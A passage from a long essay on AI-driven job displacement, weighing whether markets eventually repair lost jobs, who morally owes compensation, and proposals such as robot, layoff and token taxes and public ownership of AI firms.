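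The tax formula comes from a one-period model with no saving, borrowing or interest rate, so it cannot show how large the tax should be when rates have fallen part of the way to zero. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are working on a model of the whole economy that centers on near-zero rates.

They describe their contribution as identifying "a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis". If workers find new jobs as fast as firms automate, the effect may be too small to detect. Otherwise, it should appear as falling profits in an industry that is laying off many people because of AI, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They expect it first where many competing firms adopt the same tools, and suggest watching customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. Profits can fall during layoffs for many other reasons, especially weak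 sales, so a researcher would have to show that the layoffs came first and that the lost customers were the people laid off.

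## The objection that the long run repairs the damage

Machines have been taking over people's work for more than two centuries, yet most people still have jobs, and those jobs pay far better than jobs did in 1800. An opponent of charging firms can therefore accept that displaced workers suffer but argue that lower prices and new kinds of work eventually restore both jobs and wages without intervention, so a tax on automation would mostly delay the recovery.

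### How an economy replaces lost jobs

A firm that saves on labour can cut its price, and it may then sell so much more that it needs as many workers as before. The Dispatch's *The Economics of AI and the Impending Robot Takeover, Part I* (2024) quotes the economist James Bessen on how this happened to American bank tellers. An urban branch needed about 21 tellers before cash machines and about 13 afterwards. Branches became cheaper to run and deregulation let banks expand, so banks opened more of them. By Bessen's account, the new branches offset the lost teller jobs, and teller jobs grew slightly faster than the labour force after 2000. Bessen warned that this might not last, and teller numbers have since fallen as customers switched to banking on their phones.

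When machines make a product cheaper, customers may not buy enough more of it to keep all its makers employed. Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, imagined machines that let the same workers make four times as many stockings when people want only twice as many. Half the stocking makers then have to leave the trade. But customers who spend less on stockings can buy other things, and the makers of those things will need staff. Ricardo agreed with Adam Smith that the stomach limits the desire for food, while the desire for furniture, clothes and comforts has no clear limit.

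If the firm doesn't cut its price, its owners have more profit to invest, and other people get work building what they invest in. Falling wages also bring back jobs, because firms hire more workers when labor is cheaper. But those jobs pay less, so they do little for someone who used to earn more.

Each channel can be slow or blocked. *In the long run, automation is good for workers*, a 2019 World Economic Forum essay, points out that laid-off workers cut their spending immediately, perhaps well before competition lowers prices. Where a few large firms dominate a market, they may keep the savings instead of lowering prices. Even if each job loss is temporary, a steady run of labour-saving inventions can keep many people out of work for years. Karl Marx denied that any of these channels worked, because he thought capitalism needed a growing army of unemployed people to keep profits up. The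 growth of jobs and wages since then is strong evidence against this view.

The modern evidence on total employment is mostly reassuring. The Dispatch cites a review of many studies by Kerstin Hötte and two other economists, who concluded that new jobs appear to have more than made up for those that technology removed. Results for robots are more mixed. A study of Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 found that firms that adopted robots increased employment by about 10%, while those that didn't lost many jobs. Some of the adopters' growth therefore came at their competitors' expense. A comparison of 17 countries found no significant effect of robots on total hours worked, but some signs of shorter hours for less skilled workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of 3.3 jobs lost nationally per robot already allows for cheaper goods and higher profits, so the recovery there was incomplete.

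### Why Ricardo changed his mind

In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles*, in which he called his earlier opinion a mistake.

His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which covers next year's wages and leaves £2,000 in profit. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 to live on, which leaves £5,500 for wages. He is as rich as before and the machine will keep his profit at £2,000 a year, but he can now pay well under half his old workforce.

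The employer in this example cares about profit, while workers depend on the total that the business produces. A machine that halves production but leaves profit unchanged does the employer no harm. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often hurt them did not come from "prejudice and error".

Ricardo still expected a recovery. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more out of the same profit, and the new savings would employ more people each year until the demand for labour was as great as before. He added that inventions in practice arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings instead of money that was already paying wages. Campaigners for an automation tax can use his account of the harm, but he opposed any attempt to discourage machinery because he thought owners would take their capital abroad, and the country would then lose all the work it supported, not just some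 of it.

### The handloom weavers and Engels' pause

Ricardo never explained which events had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think it was probably the fate of the cotton weavers. The mechanization of spinning had gone well. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. The large supply of cheap yarn had to be woven, so spinners who lost their work could take up a handloom, and weavers lived well from about 1780 to 1800.

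Weavers' average weekly earnings then fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820, and more than halved in real terms. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food on average around 1800, and only 103 pounds around 1820. Power looms cannot explain all of the fall, because Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers, whose numbers were still growing. Weaving was easy to learn, and the thousands of people who had crowded into it, including former spinners, probably pushed pay down as well. When power looms spread in the 1820s, the weavers had few other jobs to move to, since spinning was already mechanised and the cotton factories were not hiring fast enough to take them all.

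Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers shared in the gains only after railways and heavy industry had created new tasks, which were not widespread until after 1850, and after workers had won the vote and the right to bargain through unions. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, the recovery depended partly on politics, and the history is not evidence that markets would have produced it on their own.

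The weavers were one trade, and historians disagree about how the average worker fared. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the pause in wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending. In Allen's model, new machines made capital scarce and profitable, owners invested part of their profits, and wages caught up once enough capital had accumulated.

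Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the gap with newer data and found it much smaller. The size of the gap also depends on which wage series historians use. Allen quoted one by Charles Feinstein, and Gregory Clark built another with different prices. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, used the pay of workers hired by the year because nobody knows how many days a day labourer worked.

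| Rise in Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer data | 38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

The pause disappears with the highest wage figure. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher series, and Allen replies that wages paused in Clark's figures too, though less clearly. But Crafts also disputes Allen's claim that labour's share of national income fell. That share depends on what wages cost employers relative to the prices of what Britain produced, and cotton cloth was getting cheaper much faster than the food and housing that workers paid for. Measured that way, pay kept up with output, so labour's share barely changed, and profits grew mainly at the expense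 of landowners. The fall in export prices also suggests that some of the benefit of British machines went to foreign customers through lower prices.

Population growth may matter more than machines. Crafts and Mills (2023), in *Considering the counterfactual*, estimate that before 1760 the English population could grow by 0.4% a year without lowering real wages, and afterwards by 1.5%. Population grew so fast in the early Industrial Revolution that the same growth in an earlier age would have been catastrophic for wages. On this evidence, machinery may have saved the average worker from much lower wages, but it did not save the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson call the collapse in weavers' wages "incontrovertible", and it is consistent with any of the averages in the table.

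### New kinds of work

The most hopeful channel is the creation of new kinds of work. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured this with the index of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's answers about their work. Clerks add a title when enough people report a job that doesn't fit any on the list. "Airplane designer" entered in 1950, "conference planner" in 1990 and "technician, wind turbine" in 2010. By this measure, about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles were added after 1940.

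The figure is approximate because the Census Bureau does not count the people in each title. Autor and colleagues therefore assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, so were half of its jobs. Many new titles also describe specialised forms of old work, such as fingernail care. Even so, the country would look very different if its list of jobs had not changed since 1940.

New work has moved away from the people who most need it. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980, it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. For workers without a college education, low-paid personal and health services have replaced most of the lost middle-paid work. When a typist becomes a home carer, total employment stays the same but the typist's pay falls.

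Autor and colleagues then asked where new work comes from. They compared the text of American patents with descriptions of workers' tasks and with job titles that describe what an occupation provides. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matched the tasks of mail handlers, so it counted as automation. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the services of nail technicians, so it counted as augmentation, meaning it let the occupation offer more. New titles appeared and employment grew where there was more augmentation. Automation brought no new titles and reduced employment. The pattern held when they looked only at patents that followed from breakthroughs about twenty years earlier, which makes it less likely that growing occupations were just attracting inventors.

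This weakens the claim that automation creates new work to replace the work it removes, at least within an occupation. Automation could still create jobs elsewhere by making customers richer, which a comparison between occupations would miss. The two kinds of invention also tend to reach the same occupations together, so a poorly targeted tax on one could easily hit the other.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe two opposing effects: displacement, as machines take over tasks, and reinstatement, as new tasks appear that people do better. The balance between them seems to have worsened for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds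 that the average real wage in Britain and the United States was flat after 1970, as it had been between 1770 and 1840.

### Whether innovation deserves a subsidy

Some economists think the government should encourage labour-saving technology because its inventors receive so little of its value. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that American innovators outside farming have kept about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations since the Second World War. They capture about 7% at first, but their share falls as competitors catch up. Suppose an invention would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $200 million to the country. At 2.2%, the inventor would earn $4.4 million, too little to justify developing it. The benefit to others is an externality too, and Pigou's reasoning supports a payment to the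 inventor.

An insurer that replaces its billing clerks with software it bought has not invented anything. It pays for the tool and keeps the saving until its competitors buy the same tool. If prices then fall, that is a price effect, which does not justify a subsidy. Competitors may learn from how the insurer reorganises its office around the software, but that benefit is much smaller than the one Nordhaus measured.

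The argument still partly applies to adoption, because software usually sells for more than it costs to supply one more copy. The example of the clerk whose next-best job paid $18 assumed that the firm's $25 software used up $25 of resources, so the country lost $7 an hour. If $10 of that price were the developer's profit, the country would gain $3 instead. A tax on using the software would also shrink the market for the next invention. A government could offset that effect by subsidising research while it charges firms for displacement, but it would still have to set the charge below the clerk's loss to allow for the developer's profit.

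A powerful supplier could also keep far more than 2.2%. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist. In the model, firms replace staff, who crowd into other work and drive down pay there. The monopolist raises its fees until firms barely gain from using AI, so prices at home hardly fall and the profits go abroad. Both the price channel and the investment channel then fail. Athey and Scott Morton suggest regulating both the access fee and the usage fee, because a supplier limited on one will raise the other. They also want the government to help other sectors, such as health care and education, make good use of displaced workers.

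### What a recovery does not repay

When economists say that a change is good on the whole although some people lose, they are usually relying on a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. The building kits pass, because customers gain $10,000 a week and carpenters lose $9,000. Kaldor thought that whether to compensate the losers was a political question outside the economist's competence.

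The test treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone and assumes that money can move from winners to losers at no cost. If collecting and distributing the carpenters' $9,000 cost more than $1,000, customers could not fully compensate them and still come out ahead.

Hicks later argued that if a country keeps making changes that pass the test, almost everyone will probably be better off after enough time, because the losers from one change will gain from others. This is the most persuasive form of the long-run objection, but it depends on losses falling on different people each time. Since 1980, automation has repeatedly hit routine jobs, while much of the new work for people without degrees has been badly paid. A claims manager who loses a career at 55 also has few years left to benefit from other inventions.

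Average wages can recover even if none of the workers who were hurt do. A thirty-year wait, though short in the history of an economy, covers most of a working life. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 was 54 when the pause in wage growth that Allen describes ended, and handloom weaving never revived. The American men Davis and von Wachter studied were still earning less twenty years after a mass layoff than similar men who had kept their jobs.

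An eventual recovery also doesn't show that firms automate at the right speed in the meantime. If the mill were due to close in twenty years, its smoke would still be worth taxing until then. Beraja and Zorzi's automation tax follows this logic and fades out as workers settle into new occupations. A loss that lasts two years does justify a smaller tax than one that lasts twenty. In Allen's account, profits earned during the pause financed the investment that ended it, so a tax that took those profits and spent them on something else might have made the pause longer.

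### Whether AI will follow the pattern

In May 2026 David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy". Lichtenberg reports that George accuses its believers of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. Farm machinery eliminated about a third of American employment in the early twentieth century, and workers moved to factories, offices and hospitals. Spreadsheets removed about a million bookkeeping jobs, while the number of financial analysts grew by about 1.5 million. George expects new jobs to follow AI too, because people who can get something more cheaply find new things to want.

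This is a good answer to predictions of permanent mass unemployment based on the number of tasks AI can do. It does not answer the case for charging firms, because replacing the clerk with the $18 alternative was wasteful even though she had another job to go to. George's figures also do not show that any bookkeeper became an analyst.

The economist Anton Korinek rejects the historical comparison. If companies succeed in building AI that can do whatever people can, Korinek told *The New York Times* in February 2026, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Farm machinery could not do office work, so displaced farm workers had other work to move into. Software that learned new tasks as quickly as people do could take over those tasks as soon as they appeared, and reinstatement would stop. Ricardo raised the same possibility in an 1821 letter, writing that if machines could do all the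 work, "there would be no demand for labor".

People might still find work in the future Korinek describes, because computing power would be limited and some customers would pay extra for human work. But an employer would rarely pay a person more than the AI would cost. Jobs could survive while pay fell, much as the number of handloom weavers grew while their earnings collapsed.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. According to Lichtenberg, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace sorts the participants into the alarmed, the patient and the excited, who differ over how fast AI will improve, how fast firms will adopt it and whether new jobs will appear in time. The alarmed expect AI to speed up AI research itself. They can point to an OpenAI test in which expert judges preferred the newest models' work 83% of the time on tasks that take people seven hours on average. The patient,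 who include Acemoglu and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have argued that the models are unreliable and that organisations are slow to change. The models' progress during 2026 has weakened the first argument more than the second. American factories began switching from steam to electricity in the 1890s and took until about 1940 to finish, which gave workers time to retire or retrain. Most academic economists surveyed expect only modest departures from past trends, though they accept that faster progress could cause severe disruption.

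David Autor thinks AI could help restore the middle-paid jobs that earlier computers removed, depending on how people use it, but he calls this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". The patent evidence supports his caution, because new work followed inventions that let people offer more but not inventions that took over their tasks. If that pattern continues, a government would want to discourage replacing workers without discouraging tools that help them, and would need a way to tell the two apart.

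If Korinek is right, the long run will not repair the damage. But very cheap software would also weaken the case for a tax on each automated job. People's incomes would then depend mainly on who owned the software and how governments taxed its owners.

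## Whether causing a job loss creates a duty to pay

Even if firms automated at exactly the right speed and wages eventually recovered, a clerk replaced by software could still ask why she, rather than her employer, should bear the loss. The employer might answer that it caused the loss but did not wrong her.

### Mill on people who lose out

John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher and economist, gave the classic version of this answer in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that society could be justified in interfering with someone's actions only if they harmed others, but that such harm was not always enough. Whoever wins a place in an overcrowded profession or does best in a competitive examination gains from the wasted effort of others. In his view, these "disappointed competitors" have no legal or moral right to be spared their loss, and society should step in only if the winner used force,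 fraud or treachery.

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill seems to side with the workers who lose from machinery. He accepted Ricardo's point that an improvement can make its owner richer while leaving less to pay workers, but like Ricardo, he expected such losses to be rare and thought that machinery benefits workers in the end.

But he added that the eventual benefit "does not discharge governments from the obligation of alleviating" the harm to people alive now. He thought legislators should slow the spread of machines if it ever became fast enough to seriously reduce the funds for employing labour. Even improvements that looked harmless put some group of workers out of a job, he argued, and nothing deserved a legislator's care more than people "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity".

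The two books are consistent because the duty they describe falls on the government. A weaver cannot demand that a mill owner give up power looms or compensate him for installing them, but he can expect help from the state. Mill did not think the mill owner had a right to be left alone, either. In *On Liberty* he calls trade "a social act", which society may regulate, and says restraints on it are wrong only because they fail to produce the results people want. *J.S. Mill and Market Harms* also interprets him as holding that the state may in principle prevent losses people suffer through markets, but is usually wiser not to. A follower of Mill could therefore support public help for displaced clerks, and even a slower rollout of AI, without believing any employer had wronged them.

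Philosophers disagree about whether a loss that comes through prices counts as a harm. Endörfer, in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, argues that people who accept Mill's harm principle cannot easily exclude such losses and may have to treat them like any other harm. *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities* replies that, without a better argument, price effects give no cause for moral concern. Much depends on what "harm" means. If any severe loss counts, a man who calls off his wedding harms his fiancée, and the state has some reason to prevent it. If harming someone means taking what she has a right to, a clerk whose job is automated has to show that she had a right to it.

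### Who holds the right to the job

Coase thought economists were wrong to ask only how to restrain a business that harms its neighbour, because restraining the business harms it too. In his example, a confectioner's noisy machinery disturbed a doctor at work. Silencing the machinery would protect the doctor at the confectioner's expense, so someone has to decide which of them should be allowed to harm the other. The two cannot bargain until the law has settled who holds the right.

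Employers and workers are in the same position. Take the two clerks who each earn $30 an hour and whom $25 software could replace. One could earn $18 elsewhere and the other $28. If each can bargain freely with her employer, the outcome depends on the law like this:

| | Next-best job pays $18 | Next-best job pays $28 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer has the right to dismiss her | She stays, on $25 an hour or less | She leaves with nothing |
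| She has the right to stay | She stays, on $30 an hour | She leaves with a payment of $2 to $5 for each hour of lost work |

As with the mill and the laundry, the law changes only who ends up richer, so efficiency cannot show whether the clerk had a right to stay. Someone who says that the firm must pay because it caused the loss assumes this right, while someone who says that the job was always the firm's to take away assumes there was none.

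Coase also suggested thinking of the right to do something harmful as a factor of production, like land or fertiliser, whose cost is the loss that other people suffer. In most of the United States an employer can dismiss people without giving a reason, so it can use this factor without paying for it at the time, and a law requiring severance pay would set a price. Employers may reply that they already pay through higher wages, which workers demand because they know they can be dismissed. That is plausible for a contractor with several offers, but much less so for a clerk who took her job twenty years before anyone imagined the software that would replace her.

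Coase's argument also counts against charging the firm for the whole loss. In his example, a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. The factory could stop it for $90, and the people nearby could avoid it for $40, for instance by moving away. A $100 tax makes the factory spend $90 on a problem that $40 would solve. Now suppose a translator will lose $10,000 if software replaces her, a $4,000 course would prevent the loss, and keeping her would cost the firm $9,000 more than the software. A $10,000 charge would lead the firm to keep her, which costs $5,000 more than the course. She should take the course because it costs less, but that doesn't determine who should pay for it.

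### Whether law or long service can create a claim

A right to a job could be modeled on property rights. Econlib's *Do Externalities Matter for Economic Analysis?* describes the view of the economists Boudreaux and Meiners that property rights are a "bundle of expectations". In a market economy, owners expect the law to protect their property from physical damage but not from a fall in its price. A new barber may take customers from the shop next door but may not break its mirrors. By this standard, the clerk replaced by software has lost nothing that belonged to her, because she can still do the same work and only its price has fallen.

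A general right to be protected from competition would also be self-defeating, because the clerk beat other applicants for her job and each of them would have had the same right against her.

But if rights rest on expectations, an employer or a legislature can create them. A contract can promise a year's notice. British law entitles employees with two years' service to redundancy pay that rises with the time they have worked. Such laws have costs, but nothing in economics rules them out, and an employer who knows about them in advance can take them into account when hiring.

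Long service can also support a moral claim where the law gives none. A claims manager who has spent fifteen years learning one insurer's systems has invested in knowledge that is valuable only there. She may also have accepted modest pay early on because her managers talked about a career. An insurer that encouraged that expectation, benefited from it and then dismissed her has done something close to what Mill called treachery.

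The manager's claim is narrower than the one campaigners make. It covers the years she invested and the promises she relied on, which may come to much less than her lost earnings. A call-centre worker dismissed after six months has hardly any claim of this kind. The manager's claim would be just as strong if the insurer moved her work abroad instead of automating it, because it arises from how the firm treated her.

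### Five ways to end up without the job

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company suffers the same loss in each of these cases:

| What happens | Who causes the loss | Do they gain? | Had they employed or encouraged her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her employer automates her work | Her employer | Yes | Yes |
| A rival takes her employer's customers | The rival | Yes | No |
| Customers decide to go without insurance | The customers | Yes, they save the premium | No |
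| A new insurer opens with software where it would once have hired her | The new insurer, arguably | Yes | No |
| Her employer urges her to move to a town it dominates, then closes the office | Her employer | Yes | Yes, and it urged her to move |

When customers cause a worker to lose her job and gain by it, nobody would make them compensate her. So causing a loss is not enough to create a duty to pay, even when whoever caused it gained from it. An employer that automates differs from the customers in having employed her, which is probably why some people think it should pay.

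Charging only firms that lay off workers would put them at a disadvantage against new firms that automate from the start. Suppose an old insurer employs 200 clerks and replaces 100 of them with software, while a new one opens with the software and 20 staff. If only the old insurer pays, the law penalises the firm that provided jobs for decades. The new insurer can then undercut it, and the remaining 100 clerks may lose their jobs to a rival that owes them nothing. To charge the new insurer as well, the government would have to guess how many clerks it would have hired without the software.

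The clerk who moved has the strongest claim. She might have paid $150,000 for a house that is worth $60,000 after the office closes. That loss is a price effect, which people usually have to accept, but she bought the house because the company asked her to move, when it knew far more about its plans than she did. She would have the same claim if the company had closed the office to save rent. A county that built roads and a school at the company's urging could make a similar case, though it presumably had lawyers and could have asked for guarantees.

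### Why technology and not trade or fashion

Anyone who wants special treatment for workers displaced by technology, but not for hatters who lost their jobs, needs a reason. One reason is that employers choose to automate, whereas nobody decides that hats will go out of fashion. But employers also choose to move work abroad, so this reason would cover those job losses too.

The speed of job losses is a better reason to help displaced workers. If AI displaces many people at once, each of them will find fewer vacancies, and Mill thought legislators should act in such a case. But speed matters whatever causes the losses. A sudden flood of imports that closed a whole industry would justify the same help, and automation slow enough for workers to retire would justify less.

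Governments have sometimes favoured workers displaced by trade instead. The United States long ran a separate programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports. This makes some sense, because a government that opens its borders to imports has made a decision on the workers' behalf and is responsible for it. No legislature decided to invent language models, but Congress did lower the tax on software and equipment well below the tax on labour, so it has some responsibility for the jobs that firms automated to take advantage of the difference.

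Parr (2022), in *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, proposes basing policy on people's own ambitions and their attitudes to the risk that technology will put them out of work, so that the state does not decide how valuable work is in a person's life. Parr writes about automation, but the reasoning is hard to confine to it. Someone deciding how much insurance to buy against job loss would care how much income she stood to lose and for how long. She would have little reason to pay more to insure against losing her job to software than against losing it to a change in consumer taste.

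### Choosing who should pay

Someone always bears the cost of a job loss, and by default it is the worker. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick considered a similar problem, airport noise, in a passage that *When Jack and Jill Make a Deal* (1992) quotes. Society can leave the cost with the homeowners, spread it among everybody, or charge the airports, airlines and passengers who benefit. Nozick thought that charging those who benefit, "if feasible, seems fairest". A libertarian may well refuse to extend this reasoning from noise pollution to lost trade, but the passage shows that the idea of charging those who gain has support outside the left.

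For AI there are at least three ways to single out a payer, and each points to different people:

| | AI developer | Firm that uses AI | Shareholders | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever causes the loss | In part: it sells the tool but doesn't choose who goes | Yes, it decides to dismiss | Hardly, unless they control the firm | In part, by choosing the cheaper seller |
| Whoever gains | Yes, if it has few competitors | Yes, until rivals copy it | Yes, while profits last | Yes, once prices fall |
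| Whoever can best afford it | Often, if it is large and profitable | Varies, since failing firms automate too | The rich ones, but not small pension savers | Only the better-off |

Experts who rate responsibility for inequality and unemployment lean towards the firm that uses AI. *Unmitigated?* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. They rated the responsibility of businesses that deploy AI at 3.9 ("high") and that of specialised AI developers at 3.4 ("moderate"). We can't tell from such ratings which principle the experts had in mind. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), for example, surveyed 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and defined responsibility as a mix of who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen.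 Across AI risks in general, they put the most responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments and other rule-makers.

Charging whoever gains is appealing because the winners would actually compensate the losers, whereas the Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that they could. But the winners change over time as rivals copy the software and prices fall. With the building kits, the gain went to customers, so the kit factory would have been the wrong party to charge. Whoever is charged may also pass the cost on through prices or wages.

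The money to compensate workers may also not be available when they need it. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI's total gains exceed displaced workers' losses, so taxes on the income from producing AI could compensate them and leave nobody worse off. But AI companies' profits may not be large enough to fund this compensation alone until later. Until then, the government might also have to tax others who gain from AI, such as the highly paid staff who build it and the owners of specialised equipment. It could also borrow to compensate workers immediately and tax the winners later.

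The principle that whoever can best afford it should pay amounts to a case for taxing the rich, which people can accept or reject whatever they think about automation. It applies to a rich football club as much as to a rich AI company.

The remaining choice is to charge everybody, as the duty Mill places on governments and Parr's insurance suggest. Public help can reach the hatter, the graduate who never got a first job and the clerk whose employer went bankrupt, and nobody has to prove which firm caused which job loss. But, as when taxpayers compensate the laundry, it gives firms no new reason to automate less.

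### A debt for the training data

In *A Debt, Not an Externality* (2026), pastormiles, an American pastor who blogs about AI, accepts the tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose but rejects their reason for it, that job displacement is an externality. The pastor argues that a factory could in principle make the same steel without smoke, but a language model could not exist without the legal briefs, medical notes and computer code that people wrote. On this view, displaced workers are the model's unpaid suppliers. Citing the Bible's commands against withholding wages, the pastor calls what they are owed a debt.

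The best available reason for treating AI differently from trade, fashion and older machines is that AI is built using copies of workers' past work. The inventors of the power loom did not need copies of everything weavers had made. The argument also doesn't require proof that firms automate too much, because a debt for using that work would be due even if the automation were worthwhile.

But this argument leads to a different payer and different payees. The developer owes the debt because it took the text to train the model, while an insurer that bought a subscription has already paid for what it uses. The developer owes money to a lawyer whose briefs trained the model, even if her practice is thriving, but not to a warehouse worker replaced by a robot that was not trained on his work. Salaried employees also wrote many of the briefs and notes, so in law the work often belongs to their employers,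 some of whom are now replacing workers. And what a developer should have paid for one person's documents could be a tiny fraction of what that person loses with the job.

Paying people what they are owed for the work that trained a model might not save any jobs. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform where AI-generated content competes with the work of two creators. AI displaces more of the creators' work when they receive a share of its revenue than when they receive nothing, even though the AI content has the same quality and price in both cases. If AI takes the whole market, both creators earn only their shares of its revenue, and the one who made the better work earns no more than the other. A tax would not settle the debt unless the government passed the money on to the people whose work trained the model.

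### The public as part-owner

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz avoid the problem of working out each writer's share by treating the public as a part-owner of AI. They propose a one-time tax that companies making generative AI would pay in their own stock. They justify the tax by four harms, the first of which is the unauthorised use of millions of copyrighted works. They also expect the winners from AI to be easy to find. Their *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* argues that the trillion-dollar valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 rested on an expected "vast transfer of wealth from labor to capital", as customers use AI to cut their payrolls.

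Senator Bernie Sanders took up the plan in June 2026 with a bill that would make the biggest AI companies owe the public half their equity, according to TaxProf Blog's extract from *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026). According to Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026), seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund, which would pay out 5% of its value each year in direct payments to Americans and in measures such as health care, education and housing.

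Suppose the bill covered two companies worth $1 trillion each. The fund would hold $1 trillion and pay out $50 billion a year, or about $150 for each American. That would do very little for a claims manager who has lost 1.7 years' pay. The same $50 billion could instead give $20,000 each to 2.5 million displaced workers, but then it would no longer be an owner's dividend, and there would have to be some other reason to favour them over everyone else whose writing the companies used.

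Public ownership has one advantage over a fixed compensation scheme. If AI replaces so many people that profits soar, the public's shares will rise in value as the need grows, and if the predictions are wrong, the companies will have given up less. But the argument for public ownership also applies outside the United States, since the models also learned from people in Lagos and Manila, who would receive nothing. The insurer that replaced its clerks would not have to give up any shares either, because it only uses AI.

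## Charging firms: taxes on automation, layoffs and AI use

A government that wants to charge the insurer that replaces its clerks, and not just the developer of its software, has to tie the charge to something it can count. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on things as varied as data centres' water and large inheritances. The taxes aimed most directly at displacement are charged on machines, dismissals or the use of AI, and firms can avoid each of them in a different way.

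| Charge | What the government counts | How a firm can pay less without keeping its workers |
|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | Robots or software that replace workers | Describe the purchase as something else, or buy the finished work from abroad |
| Layoff tax | Workers dismissed | Leave vacancies unfilled, use contractors, or never hire staff in the first place |
| Token tax | AI use, measured in tokens or in money | Run its own model, or buy from a supplier the tax office cannot see |

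### Taxing the machine

The best-known estimates of a robot tax come from models in which firms automate efficiently and the government considers giving up some of that efficiency to make incomes more equal. These models do not treat displacement as an externality. Costinot and Werning (2019) estimate in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that the best tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the final version in 2023.

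Their argument is that a robot tax can help with redistribution because the government knows what people earn but not what kind of work they can do. Robots lower the pay of some workers, such as machine operators, relative to others. The government would like to top up the operators' wages, but it has to treat everyone on $40,000 alike. It can redistribute through the income tax, but higher rates discourage people from earning more. A tax on robots leads firms to use slightly fewer of them, which raises operators' pay relative to everyone else's and reduces the need to redistribute through the income tax. The robot tax also makes the country produce a little less than it could. If the government could set a separate tax rate for each kind of work, it could help the operators without that loss, and the best robot tax would be zero.

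Costinot and Werning based the rate mainly on estimates of how robots had changed pay at different points on the income scale, which they took from Acemoglu and Restrepo's early work on American robots. Using similar evidence on Chinese imports, they found a best tariff of only 0.03 to 0.11%. Robots and imports had changed wages by similar amounts, but robots were a much smaller part of the economy, so each dollar spent on them widened the pay gap more.

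A tax of this size would save few jobs. A 3.7% tax on the $25-an-hour software that replaced the billing clerk would raise its price by 93 cents an hour, and the firm would still save about $4 an hour by dismissing her.

In the 2019 version, Costinot and Werning also prove that technical progress is "always welcome" when the government is free to tax the new technology. Suppose the price of a robot falls from $100,000 to $80,000. A $20,000 tax would keep the price to employers at $100,000, so no worker would lose pay, and the government would collect $20,000 on each robot. Usually it could do better with a lower tax. Inequality can therefore justify taxing the use of robots, but not discouraging the invention of better ones. The proof assumes that the government does set the tax and that labour markets are competitive, so it does not cover the worker's surplus that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate.

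The best tax on robots may fall as robots spread. Costinot and Werning describe an economy in which it falls even though cheaper robots make incomes less equal and the government cares only about the poorest. Once a country has many robots, one more has little effect on wages. In Dizikes's *Should we tax robots?* (2022), Werning calls people who want a steep tax "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

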